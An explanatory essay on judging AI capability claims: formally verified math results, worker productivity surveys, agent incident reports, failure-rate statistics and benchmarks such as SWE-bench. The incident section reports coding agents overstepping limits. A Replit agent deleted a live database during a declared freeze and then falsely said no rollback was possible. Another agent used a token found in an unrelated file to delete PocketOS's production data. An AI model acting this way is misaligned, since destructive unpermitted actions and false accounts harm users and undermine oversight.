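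People still have to check a few things about the proof. *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, by noze, goes through these checks for results that OpenAI released in August 2026. The proof should use only the standard axioms and should not contain the command "sorry", which tells Lean to accept a step without proof. The formal statement must also mean what the author claims in ordinary language. For example, if a statement describes objects that cannot exist, any claim about all of them is trivially true, and Lean will accept it. This last check takes human judgement, but much less than reading the whole proof. For the August release, it meant reading twelve statements instead of 249 pages.

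### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematical problems. One manuscript proves a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. It is 199 pages long, but Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) point out in *On mass-produced math* that its formal statement takes only nine lines and relies on a standard definition, which leaves little room for a mismatch with the result it is meant to express.

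At release, only 42% of the results came with a complete Lean proof. OpenAI warned that the others might contain errors (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors*).

OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts the day after releasing them because of one sign error (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). The error broke an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two depended on. OpenAI also revised 14 others, in some cases repairing the proofs. The withdrawal rate of 0.4% reflects only one day of checking, and a mathematician at Cornell told Retraction Watch that he expected people to find more errors.

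Some of the papers build on one another, so an error in one can undermine others. For example, the release includes a proof that no algorithm can decide, for every equation of a certain kind, whether it has a solution in fractions. This proof relies on two other new results from the same release. If each of the three papers had an independent 95% chance of being sound, the full argument would have about an 86% chance. A Lean proof covering all three would remove this doubt.

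Unlike Cursor, OpenAI disclosed how many problems it gave its model, which was about 4,000 according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). The 372 successes are therefore about 9% of the total. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI counts 63% of the 372 as full solutions, which is about 234 problems, or 6% of those attempted. Another 27% solve special cases. Without the number attempted, a reader might think that the model solves most of what it tries. The 6% figure, on its own, doesn't show how hard the problems were. Neither percentage measures reliability, which would require repeated attempts at the same problems.

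The average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, and Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that this cost $100 to $1,000. If failed attempts cost the same, counting them raises the cost of each published result about 11 times, to between $1,100 and $11,000.

OpenAI said each result in its August release cost under $2,000 but did not disclose the number of failures, as Willison (2026) noted in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. A user of the social network Mathstodon, theHigherGeometer (2026), repeated an unconfirmed rumour that OpenAI had tried about 500 problems to get its ten results. If so, each success could have cost as much as $100,000.

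A company can also let outsiders choose the problems, so that readers know it hasn't left out failures. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the company ran a model on all ten problems of First Proof, a challenge that outside mathematicians had written. OpenAI's chief scientist first claimed six solutions and then withdrew one, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Just Solved 5 of 10 ‘Impossible’ Math Problems*.

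Human help is the least documented part of the October release. OpenAI said most results came from a single prompt to a single agent, though the weaker Riemann result did not come from the standard procedure (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*). It published prompts and summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten results. For the other 362 problems, outsiders cannot tell whether the prompt contained a useful hint, and they cannot run the model themselves to check.

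The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026), in *Complementary remarks from Gary Marcus and Terence Tao*, objected that the public knew nothing about the model's failure rate, training or procedure. He was broadly wrong about the failure rate, because OpenAI had given the number of problems attempted. His complaint about the procedure is fair, and it matters for predicting how the model would do outside mathematics, where no checker can flag its wrong answers.

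Checking a proof also does not establish whether the theorem was worth proving. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) wrote that he knew of no direct practical use for any of the results. He expected some uses to emerge if mathematicians came to understand the ideas in the papers, which takes far longer than checking a proof.

### Who originated the Navier–Stokes proof

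On 8 September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. The proof shows that the equations describing how fluids move can break down in finite time. *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (Mills, 2026) reports that about 10,000 agents worked on it, at a cost in the "millions of dollars".

Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a researcher at Anthropic, had been working on closely related problems. Buckmaster asked whether OpenAI had learned of their approach and rushed to pursue it first, and whether private material from his use of Codex had contributed. OpenAI denied looking at either man's data, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the two approaches appeared different. The company conceded that it could not rule out that "de-identified data derived from their usage"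 had helped improve its models, but thought this unlikely.

Checking the proof cannot resolve this dispute, because it would be equally valid whether the agents found the method on their own or picked it up from Buckmaster's work. Comparing the two proofs can help, since a close match would suggest copying, but a difference does not rule out an early hint about which direction to try. Dated drafts, the prompts given to the agents and records of the training data would be better evidence. OpenAI holds most of these, and both sides have an interest in the outcome.

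What the proof shows about AI agents depends on where the method came from. If it came from Buckmaster and Alpöge, the agents carried out a very difficult plan that people had started. Otherwise, the agents also found the plan. Even then, OpenAI began its attempt only after hearing rumours that two Millennium Prize problems had been solved, and Altman said the company was curious whether its own model could do it too. The rumours gave OpenAI a reason to spend millions of dollars on a problem it might otherwise have left alone.

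## Surveys and workers' own estimates

Most office work produces nothing an outsider can test or verify, as they could with a web browser or a mathematical proof. The easiest way to find out whether AI helps with it is to ask the workers. A survey can reach thousands of them within weeks and produce an easily quoted figure, such as "26 minutes a day". But to say how much time AI saved, a worker has to estimate how long the work would have taken without it.

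### What a respondent has to do

An analyst who wrote a report with an agent in three hours, and believes it would have taken five without one, will say she saved two hours. She is recalling the three hours, perhaps hazily if she answered emails while the agent ran, and estimating the five hours for work she never did. A modest error in that estimate has a large effect on the saving. If the report would have taken four hours without the agent, she overestimated that time by 25% but reported twice the true saving.

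People also misjudge how fast they are with AI. In an experiment on simple tasks, *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) found that participants expected AI to save them 55.7 seconds, but it saved only 7.5. Most of the error came from underestimating how long they would take with AI, which they predicted would be 43.3 seconds and was actually 86.2. These were forecasts about short tasks in a chat window, so the error may not be the same size when workers look back on a week with an agent. The likely cause is the effort of operating the tool, which is easy to overlook in both cases.

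Even accurate timing can mislead if the worker stops checking the AI's work. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) contrasts a "stopwatch view" of time saved with a "ledger view", which compares two whole workflows up to the point where somebody uses the result. In the paper's model, a worker who trusts the AI m times as much as is warranted looks faster on the clock but loses κ(m − 1 − ln m) minutes, where κ is the average time it takes to find an existing error. If κ is 10 minutes, the loss is about 3 minutes when m is 2 and about 16 minutes when m is 4, though a survey would record time saved in both cases.

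### METR's survey of technical workers

METR's survey ran from February to April 2026 and had 349 respondents, including 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, 129 academics and doctoral students, and 48 founders and managers. One question was about speed, and respondents estimated how much longer their tasks would have taken without AI. Three were about value, which METR defined as what the respondents, their team or their leadership would find valuable. For these, respondents estimated how many months they would have needed without AI to deliver work as valuable as last month's, how many copies of themselves, working without AI, their team would have to hire to replace them, and what fraction of the value they would have produced without AI.

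METR designed the months and fraction questions so that one answer would be roughly the reciprocal of the other, but the answers differed noticeably. The median for speed was 3 times, while the three medians for value ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. Wording alone can therefore change the reported gain in value from 40% to 100%, even when the same people describe the same work.

When asked the same question about each date, the median respondent estimated a value multiple of 1.3 for March 2025 and 2 for March 2026, and forecast 2.5 for March 2027. Respondents gave all three answers in 2026, so the answers reflect beliefs about the trend and do not measure it. METR notes that the 1.3 agrees with the speedup that developers felt in its 2025 trial, but those developers had overestimated AI's effect on their time by about 40 percentage points, so the two self-reported figures could agree because they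 share the same error.

METR also looked for contradictions within each person's answers, such as working time that added up to far more than 100%, or a large gain in speed alongside a loss of value. It removed 10 of the original 359 respondents for having many such problems, though only about a third of respondents had none. These checks can catch careless answers, but someone who sincerely and wrongly believes that AI has doubled the value of their work will pass them if they answer consistently.

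Outside evidence gave less reason to trust the estimates. Seven respondents gave at least two value estimates of 10 times or more. METR could find public output from two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. It had doubts about two others, lacked the information to judge two more, and thought the last had agents doing an impressive amount of work, though the gain was probably in quantity. Extreme answers are the most likely to be wrong, so these cases are weak evidence about the median.

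METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of change in value of any group. They knew about the organization's earlier findings on overestimation, and METR weakly favors the explanation that this knowledge made their answers more accurate. Alternatively, they may have overcorrected, or their work may offer fewer chances to benefit from AI. If METR's preferred explanation is right, the other groups' estimates are too high, but the survey cannot confirm that explanation.

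The sample is another weakness. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, although the rate was much higher among METR's staff and their contacts. About 70% of participants were paid, with an average payment of $200. People with unusual views on AI may have been more willing to finish a long questionnaire, so the medians describe the respondents better than they describe technical workers in general.

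### Tasks that people do only because AI made them cheap

Task substitution can inflate a reported time saving by many hours. Suppose a researcher has an agent build a tool for organizing her notes. Building it by hand would have taken 20 hours, and with the agent it takes 2 hours of her time, so she reports 18 hours saved. But the tool was worth only 2 hours of effort to her, and she would never have built it without the agent. Since she spent 2 hours on it, she gained nothing. If it had taken only half an hour of her time, she would have gained 1.5 hours but reported 19.5.

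The researcher's arithmetic is correct, but it answers a question about her new mix of tasks. METR (2026) distinguishes the tasks people did before they had AI from the tasks they do now, and shows that under some simplifying assumptions:

uplift on old tasks ≤ uplift in value ≤ uplift on new tasks

The first quantity is too low because it ignores the benefit of moving to tasks where AI helps more. The last is too high because it assumes that a worker without AI would do the same tasks, including those that nobody would have done by hand.

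METR illustrates this with an engineer who divides an eight-hour day equally between documents and pull requests. Each document or pull request takes an hour, until AI halves the time for a pull request. Before AI, the engineer finished four documents and four pull requests a day. That work now takes 6 hours instead of 8, an uplift of 1.33. With AI, the engineer finishes four documents and eight pull requests a day, which would have taken 12 hours without it, an uplift of 1.5. If the value of a day's work is the square root of the number of documents times the number of pull requests, it rises from 4 to 5.66, an uplift of 1.41. In a second example, the time for a pull request falls from five hours to one, and the three measures differ much more.

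| Measure | Pull request falls from 1 hour to ½ hour | Pull request falls from 5 hours to 1 hour |
|---|---|---|
| Uplift on old tasks | 1.33 | 1.67 |
| Uplift in value | 1.41 | 2.24 |
| Uplift on new tasks | 1.50 | 3.00 |

An engineer in the second example could honestly report a gain of 67% or a tripling, depending on which tasks came to mind. The ordering holds only if people know how much AI helps with each task and divide their time accordingly. METR acknowledges that the ordering can reverse when people misjudge how much AI helps.

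Cunningham and Whitfill (2026), in *Formal Uplift*, call work that people take on only because AI has made it easy "Cadillac tasks". One of the two researchers began building personal apps once Claude could produce a working one in a single attempt. Work that would have taken months took minutes, but he had built almost no apps before, which suggests that they were never worth much to him. For such tasks, the time saved can exceed the real gain by any factor. As another example, Kwa (2026) reports that people at METR have redone a project's entire statistical method for one sanity check.

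Task substitution may also inflate the figures AI companies collect from their own staff. According to Kwa, the median respondent to an Anthropic survey in March 2026 reported 4 times as much output. METR suspects that people answering Anthropic's surveys compare the time their new tasks would take with and without AI. METR (2026) also reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. It criticized the staff survey behind the report for its sample size, framing and coarse questions, and concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk.

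### Codex engineers and the 24-hour day

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, put the same counterfactual question to AI models instead of workers. It studied 41 core contributors to the public code of OpenAI's Codex agent. Three models read each merged pull request and estimated how long an experienced engineer would need to reproduce it without AI. Epoch took the median of the three estimates, spread those hours over the days the contributor worked on the change, and added up each person's hours for each day.

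In the second quarter of 2026, 8% of these contributor-days held more than 24 hours of estimated work, which nobody could do by hand in a day. The share was 2% a year earlier, but that was only two days out of 101. It was around 1% in the second half of 2025, based on about 1,000 days, so nearly all of the increase came in 2026.

Epoch treats its estimates as only an upper bound on the time saved, because without AI the engineer would have written less code or designed it differently. An engineer who produced an estimated 30 hours of work in an eight-hour day may therefore have saved less than 22 hours. The bound is also uncertain, because on the median pull request the highest of the three models' estimates was 2.5 times the lowest, and Epoch had no record of engineers doing the same work by hand to show which was closest. If all three models' estimates were too low, the true saving could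 exceed the bound.

Epoch adapted this method from METR (2026), which had used transcripts of seven of its technical staff working with the agent Claude Code. The estimated time savings on tasks where they used it ranged from 1.5 to 13 times. The researcher who did the analysis believed the true productivity gain was substantially lower. METR's staff also gave the lowest estimates of value in the survey, so people can apparently save a lot of time on selected tasks and still gain only modestly overall.

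### Copilot in the British civil service

Microsoft 365 Copilot, which is built into programs such as Word, Outlook and Teams, is an assistant rather than an agent and mostly drafts and summarizes on request. But several British government bodies tested it on a large scale and published their methods in detail, so readers can trace how they got their figures.

The Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025) covered 20,000 staff in 12 organizations from October to December 2024 and reported an average saving of 26 minutes a day. Respondents chose a range, from "none or less than 5 minutes" to "more than an hour". The evaluators averaged the midpoints and counted the top range as 60 minutes, which could make the average too low. Nonresponse could make it too high, since only 7,115 people responded. If everyone else saved nothing, the average across all 20,000 would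 be about 9 minutes. That assumption is extreme, but nobody knows how much the others saved. The trial had no comparison group, and the evaluators could not identify how people spent the time they saved.

The Department for Business and Trade's *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025) collected more detail from fewer people. The department had 1,000 licences and analysed 300 diaries in which staff recorded a week of Copilot use. For each task, staff reported how long it took and how long they would have expected it to take without Copilot. They also noted whether they had used the output and whether they would have done the task without the tool. If the answer to either question was no, the evaluators counted the time spent as a loss.

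| Task | Mean hours saved, as reported | After adjusting for unused output | After also adjusting for tasks done only because of Copilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting documents | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| Data analysis | 2.0 | 1.7 | 0.6 |
| Brainstorming | 2.1 | 1.6 | 0.5 |
| Editing documents | 1.7 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| Generating images | 1.5 | 0.3 | −0.5 |

The last column corrects for task substitution but probably overcorrects, because it gives extra tasks no value. The column before it values them at the full time they would have taken by hand. For data analysis, the real saving is probably between 0.6 and 1.7 hours, if the diary estimates are otherwise sound.

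The department also watched 11 people do set tasks, some with Copilot and some without. Copilot users wrote better summaries of reports and took under 13 minutes, compared with more than 41 for the others. But they took longer to analyse data in Excel, 25 minutes compared with about 21, and their work scored lower. The diaries had shown a time saving for data analysis. Each group had only two or three people, so differences in skill could explain either result.

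The department found no robust evidence that the time savings improved productivity, but it said that measuring productivity had not been a key aim and that it had collected little data on it. The finding is therefore not evidence that Copilot failed to raise productivity. It also does not contradict the 26-minute estimate, because neither evaluation measured how much more the civil service produced. The department warned against comparing its results with those of other departments.

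A third evaluation, the Department for Work and Pensions' *An Evaluation of DWP's Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026), added a comparison group, so users did not have to imagine working without Copilot. It compared the time 1,716 users and 2,535 non-users spent on eight routine tasks, and reported a saving of 19 minutes a day, with a 95% interval from 17 to 22. The interval understates the uncertainty, because the estimate was only 10 to 12 minutes until the evaluators adjusted for interest in AI. They had asked about that interest after people started using Copilot, which may itself have changed it.

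The 19 minutes is also not comparable with the 26 because it is an average over the eight tasks. The separate estimates add up to 155 minutes, so someone who did all eight tasks in one day would save more than two and a half hours. Yet only 30% of users said they saved even one hour. Either few people do all these tasks daily, or the estimates are too high.

### Questions that workers can answer

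People can report whether they use a tool, and for what, without having to estimate how their week would have gone without it. In *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), nearly half of more than 600 surveyed scientists said they used AI every day. That figure is much more reliable than the same survey's finding that AI saved them nearly 7 hours a week, but it still depends on who responds. In the cross-government trial, 39% of respondents said they used Copilot several times a day, while Microsoft's logs for the Department for Business and Trade show that only about 30% of licence holders used it at all on an average working day. The survey's respondents were probably keener users than the typical licence holder.

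Surveys can also show the direction of change if the same people answer the same question each year, because a constant bias largely cancels out in the comparison. METR hopes to repeat its survey with the same participants. It also recommends that AI companies survey managers, who may judge the value of a team's work more soberly than the team does.

Better survey questions would also help. *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026) asked workers how AI had changed their hours on specific tasks, and separately asked them to rate their current output, with their output before AI set at 100. Someone who saves five hours and still answers 100 is working less, while someone who answers 120 is producing more. The cross-government trial could not distinguish between these cases.

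Complaints are especially useful because they show what an average time saving leaves out. Some Copilot users at the Department for Work and Pensions said that checking its output cancelled out the time it saved. At the Department for Business and Trade, 22% of diary respondents had noticed it present false or misleading information as fact, and lawyers and policy staff found it less suitable for work that depended on exact wording or context. The scientists reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses and substantial time spent verifying AI output, so a study that timed only their analysis and writing would miss both.

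## Incident reports

An incident report exists only if somebody noticed a failure and chose to publish it, whereas survey researchers can ask everyone in a sample whether an agent has failed them. Customers publish to warn others or to pressure a supplier, employees leak because they disagree with their managers, and suppliers often say nothing until the failure is public.

The customer and the supplier also each have a reason to put the blame elsewhere. A customer who blames the agent can avoid discussing his own backups, and a supplier may blame the user to avoid discussing its product. The most reliable facts are therefore those that both sides state, or that one side admits against its own interest.

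### Replit's agent and the deleted database

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for people in the business software industry, spent nine days building an app with an agent from the coding platform Replit. He described the software in ordinary language and left the code to the agent, a practice called "vibe coding". On 18 July he posted on X that the agent had deleted his database. SaaStr later put the loss at 1,206 records of executives and at least 1,196 company profiles. Lemkin had declared a freeze, telling the agent to change nothing, and had repeated the instruction eleven times in capital letters.

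The loss was temporary. The agent falsely told Lemkin that he could not roll the database back to an earlier version because it had destroyed all of them. The rollback worked, as Lemkin wrote the same day in posts that LatestLY reproduced.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion on 20 July and called it "unacceptable". According to NDTV, he also promised Lemkin a refund and a written analysis of what went wrong. Both sides agree that the agent could erase the app's live data because Replit used the same database for building the app and storing that data. Lemkin admitted that he had never suspected this.

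The Stack, a technology news site, was more sceptical. It said that Lemkin had not published his exact prompts or the full sequence of events, that "production" was a grand word for a pet project, and that Replit's quick-start guide described the rollback. These points make the harm look smaller, but they don't cast doubt on the deletion.

Much of the coverage repeated the agent's explanation that it had "panicked" when its database queries returned no results. When a language model is asked to explain an action, it writes a plausible answer based on the conversation so far, and that answer may have little to do with what caused the action. This agent had also just given Lemkin false information about the rollback. Lemkin told Fortune (2025) that, in hindsight, he would have challenged the agent's statements about the data.

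### Amazon and the Kiro agent

Amazon's cloud computing business, AWS, had an outage in mid-December 2025. It drew wide attention only two months later, after employees spoke to the press. The Financial Times' *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December* cited four people familiar with the matter. They said that engineers had let Amazon's Kiro coding agent change a system, that the agent had chosen to "delete and recreate the environment", and that the interruption lasted 13 hours.

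In its reply, Amazon did not deny that Kiro had made the changes. It said the cause was "user error", specifically misconfigured access controls, and that the same thing could happen with any tool or with manual work. It also said the disruption affected only Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they spend, in one of 39 regions, and that no customer had inquired about it. Amazon called the interruption "brief" without saying how long it lasted.

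The two accounts are compatible. The employees described what the agent did with its access, Amazon described why it had that access, and the outage resulted from both. Amazon is right that an engineer with the same permissions could have deleted the environment by hand. Judging agents, however, requires knowing how often an engineer would have done so compared with an agent, and Amazon published nothing on that. It did make a second person's review mandatory for production access, but that would help whether an engineer or an agent made the mistake.

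Employees also told the Financial Times that an Amazon AI tool had been at the centre of a second disruption a few months earlier. Amazon first said that user error was the cause "in both instances" and that the second had not affected a "customer facing AWS service". Its public rebuttal then called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false", which could leave readers thinking there had been no second event. A spokesperson later told GeekWire that it had happened elsewhere in Amazon, so the company was disputing only the event's location.

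Both sides had interests at stake. Amazon sells Kiro and wanted 80% of its developers to use AI tools every week. Some of the employees doubted that these tools were useful for most of their work.

A similar dispute followed in March 2026, when Amazon's shopping site had four serious incidents in a week. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) relayed a Financial Times report that an internal document had named "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents, and that someone had removed the phrase before the meeting about them. Amazon answered that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. In that incident, it said, an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon described the cause as "unrelated to AI", which is open to dispute even if its account of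 the facts is correct.

### PocketOS and its cloud supplier

In the third case, unusually, the customer and a supplier both published long statements. The customer was PocketOS, which makes booking software for car rental firms. Its founder, Jer Crane, was using Cursor's coding agent with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 model, and stored his data with the cloud company Railway. He gave the customer's side in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, published on 25 April 2026, the day after the incident.

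The agent was doing routine work in a test environment when it ran into a problem with a login credential. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume. It searched for an access token, found one in an unrelated file, and used it to send Railway a single deletion request. The volume held the live database, which was deleted within nine seconds.

Abdelwahab, a Railway employee, gave the company's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Both statements reproduce the same deletion request, so the request is not in doubt.

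| Question | Crane, the customer | Railway, the supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Did PocketOS lose its data? | Yes, everything from the past three months | No, Railway recovered all of it |
| Why could the token delete a database? | Every Railway token has full access | Narrower tokens exist, but the setup process did not make the choice obvious |
| Did backups survive? | No, they were on the deleted volume | Yes, Railway keeps separate offsite copies for disasters |
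| Why did nothing stop the deletion? | Railway's interface for programs asked for no confirmation | That interface deleted at once, while the website allowed 48 hours to undo |

Crane's main claim about the damage was out of date within two days. Tom's Hardware reported that he posted on 27 April that Railway had recovered the data. He could not have known this when he wrote his statement, because Railway had been unable to tell him for more than 30 hours whether recovery was possible. In both his case and Lemkin's, the first public account appeared before the recovery and made the loss look permanent. The loss still disrupted his customers' business that Saturday, when people arrived to collect cars and the rental firms had no record of their bookings.

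Crane blamed Cursor and Railway and said he had contacted lawyers, so he had reason to play down his own part, which included keeping a powerful token in a file the agent could read. Railway had reason to stress that the agent had bypassed the company's protections by using an old interface. The "confession" in Crane's headline, in which the agent listed the rules it had broken, is no more trustworthy than the explanation from Replit's agent. The deletion request is much better evidence.

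### What one case can prove

One confirmed failure disproves any claim that such a failure cannot happen. According to Crane, Railway's chief executive responded to the deletion by writing that it "1000% shouldn't be possible".

A good report also shows how the failure happened. In all three cases, the agent had working access to something it could destroy. Lemkin had told his agent to change nothing, and Crane's agent was under written rules against destructive commands. Instructions alone are therefore not a dependable safeguard, however firmly worded.

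Once a supplier knows how an agent caused damage, it can block that route, which makes the incident weaker evidence about the current product. Railway now gives users 48 hours to undo deletions made through its programming interface. According to Replit's documentation, its agent can no longer modify the live database. But if the agent deletes a table from the development database, publishing the app also deletes that table from the live one.

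### Admissions against interest

A small decline in an agent's work is harder to notice than a deleted database. In March 2026, users began to complain that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had become worse. Nolan (2026) covered the complaints on 14 April in *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash*. On 23 April, Anthropic traced them to three changes in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*.

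| In effect | What Anthropic changed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 4 March to 7 April | It lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium, to shorten waiting times | Users found the agent less intelligent |
| 26 March to 10 April | It tried to clear old reasoning once from sessions left idle for an hour, but a bug cleared it at every later turn | The agent became forgetful and repetitive |
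| 16 to 20 April | It told the agent to keep its text short, with final replies usually under 100 words | Scores fell by 3% on one evaluation |

Anthropic admitted that the bug got past several human and automated code reviews, several kinds of test and its staff's own use of the product. It also admitted that its evaluations and internal use did not at first reproduce the problems users described. Because Anthropic sells the coding agent, it had little to gain by inventing these failures.

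A supplier's admission of fault can be much stronger evidence than a denial. Suppose that 1,000 suppliers face a complaint and half are at fault. Of those at fault, 30% admit it, while 1% of the others wrongly accept blame. That makes 150 true admissions and 5 false ones, so an admission is correct 97% of the time. Of the 845 suppliers that deny fault, 350 are at fault, so a denial only lowers the probability of fault from 50% to 41%.

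The extra weight applies only to the parts of a statement that hurt the company. Anthropic also wrote that direct access to its models through its programming interface was unaffected and that it never intentionally degrades its models. Those claims need outside evidence, like any other company claim. The claim about degradation also depends on what counts as the model, because Anthropic deliberately chose the lower reasoning effort after its own tests showed slightly lower intelligence and much shorter waits, and it told users about the change at the time. Similarly, Anthropic reported that its newest model could find the bug in a later test while the previous one could not, which is useful information but also promotes the new model.

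A company may also admit a small fault to protect something more valuable. Amazon's admission about access controls was embarrassing for a cloud provider, but it moved blame away from Kiro. Willison (2026) concluded from Anthropic's report that the complaints were "grounded in real problems" and that the software around the models was to blame. His conclusion relied on Anthropic's own analysis, so it doesn't independently confirm that the models were sound.

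Even this unusually frank report omits the number of sessions the three changes affected. It shows that the agent got worse and why, but not how much worse it got for the typical user.

### What incident databases collect

The AI Incident Database groups press reports of such cases under numbered incidents. The PocketOS deletion is incident 1469 and has three reports, so counting reports instead of incidents would count it three times. One of the reports, Cybersecurity News' *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026), dates the deletion to "Friday, April 25", but 25 April was a Saturday, and Crane's account puts it on the 24th.

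The OECD, an intergovernmental organization of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that classifies news events as AI incidents or hazards and explains each decision. AI writes the summaries, and the OECD warns readers not to treat them as its official views. Three entries justify the warning. *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025) refers to "permanent data loss", though it is dated a day after Lemkin posted that the rollback had worked. The summary in *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) lists "significant data loss" but omits the recovery. *Amazon AWS Outages Linked to Autonomous AI Coding Tool* (2026) states that Kiro made "unauthorized changes", but the Financial Times had reported that engineers allowed them.

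These errors mostly make the agents look worse, but the databases' omissions could bias a count in either direction. A collection built from news reports misses failures that nobody published, mistakes that a reviewer caught in time, and all successful runs. It is useful for finding cases and learning how agents fail, if the reader then looks up the original statements. Laws that require companies to report incidents could fill some of the gaps.

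### From incidents to failure rates

Incident reports don't give the number of runs, which is needed to calculate a failure rate. Ten incidents in 1,000 runs would be a failure rate of 1%, which would rule out most unsupervised work, while ten in a billion runs would be one failure per 100 million. Chance adds much less uncertainty, because a count of ten is compatible with an expected count of about 5 to 18. That range is less than fourfold, while the two run totals differ by a factor of a million.

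Public incidents are also only a fraction of all failures:

public incidents = runs × failure rate × share noticed × share of those published

If people notice half of all failures and publish one in fifty of those, ten public incidents represent 1,000 failures. A rise in the number of public incidents does not necessarily mean that agents are getting worse. If the number of runs grows tenfold in a year while the failure rate halves, the count rises fivefold, assuming people notice and publish the same share of failures.

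SaaStr reports more than 750,000 uses of the apps that Lemkin later built by vibe coding. That figure is the wrong denominator for an incident rate because it counts visits to the finished software rather than runs of the agent that wrote it.

Amazon's defence raises the same problem. The company said it had seen no compelling evidence that incidents were more common with AI tools, but The Register's *Amazon insists AI coding isn't source of outages* noted that Amazon had released no data for outsiders to analyse. A list of incidents involving AI would not settle the question either. If AI tools are used in 80% of code changes and are exactly as safe as working without them, they will still be involved in about 80% of the incidents that code changes cause. A fair comparison needs the number of incidents per change, with and without AI, for changes of similar difficulty.

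A clean record has limits too. If each run fails with probability p, the chance that n independent runs all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on the failure rate is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 in the rule of three comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 100 runs without a failure, the true rate could still be as high as 3%, and after 1,000 runs, 0.3%. At 0.3%, a company that runs its agent 10,000 times a day would have 30 failures a day. Showing that the rate is below one in a million takes about 3 million runs without a failure.

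The rule assumes that someone would have noticed every failure. If people notice only half, the limit doubles to 6/n. The rule also assumes that runs are independent, which is often untrue in real work. The PocketOS deletion required a credential problem, a powerful token within the agent's reach and an interface that deleted data at once. An agent could run thousands of times in a project with no such token without revealing the danger. If 1,000 clean runs come from 20 projects, and each project's setup determines whether its runs fail, the effective n is closer to 20 and the limit is about 15%. Tests that repeat the same tasks can at least supply a known number of runs, but they must also include the conditions under which agents fail.

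## Benchmarks and simulated work

To benchmark an agent, researchers choose a fixed set of tasks, run the agent on each one and count how many it completes. This gives a known number of runs, which incident reports leave out. The result describes the agent's performance on those tasks under the benchmark's rules, and most disputes about benchmarks are about how far the tasks and rules differ from paid work.

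### How work becomes a score

Error can enter when researchers choose the tasks, when they run the agent and when they grade what it produces.

Researchers prefer tasks with clear instructions and results that a computer can grade, so benchmarks tend to leave out vague or slow work. They also remove tasks that every agent passes, because those do not separate strong agents from weak ones. The Terminal-Bench team, led by researchers at Stanford University, received 920 proposals for a benchmark of scientific work and kept 70, which reviewers had tuned to be hard for the newest models. The top score, 30% for Claude Opus 5, therefore does not mean that the model can do 30% of a laboratory's computing work. The score may also understate Opus 5's lead over its rivals, because the team tuned the tasks against Opus 5 and one other model.

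To act as an agent, a model needs a scaffold, the software that gives it tools and passes it their results. A poor scaffold, or a tight limit on time or money, makes the model look weaker than it is. Epoch AI significantly upgraded its scaffold in February 2026, according to its *SWE-bench Verified* page, so scores from before and after the upgrade may differ even for the same model.

Automated tests are cheap and usually give the same answer every time, but they check only what their author thought to check. Human judges notice more but are expensive and sometimes disagree.

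### SWE-bench and the maintainers

SWE-bench, released in 2023, is one of the most widely used tests of coding agents. Each task comes from a real problem report in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The agent receives the report and the code from before the problem was fixed. Hidden tests then check whether the agent's change fixes the problem without breaking anything else. In 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of the tasks and released 500 that passed as SWE-bench Verified.

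A project may reject code that passes the tests. In METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers, the people who decide what enters a project, reviewed 296 pull requests written by five AI models. The pull requests covered 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks and three of its 12 projects. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each change.

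The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human changes, all of which the projects had merged, and accepted 68% of them. METR used this figure to adjust the agents' scores for the maintainers' inconsistency. For example, if the maintainers accepted 34% of an agent's changes, its adjusted score was 34/68, or 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI changes that passed the tests. On average, the agents' scores were 24 percentage points lower with maintainers as judges than with automated tests.

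With only 47 human changes, the true acceptance rate could be anywhere from about 55% to 80% because of sampling error alone, and METR's intervals do not include this uncertainty. Even at 55%, the average gap would be about 16 points.

Some of the rejected changes had poor style or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke unrelated code or failed to fix the reported problem, although they had passed the tests. The agents were at a disadvantage because they had a single attempt, while human developers usually revise their work after comments. METR therefore does not claim that the agents were incapable of writing acceptable code. However, METR also made acceptance easier by telling the maintainers to ignore missing tests.

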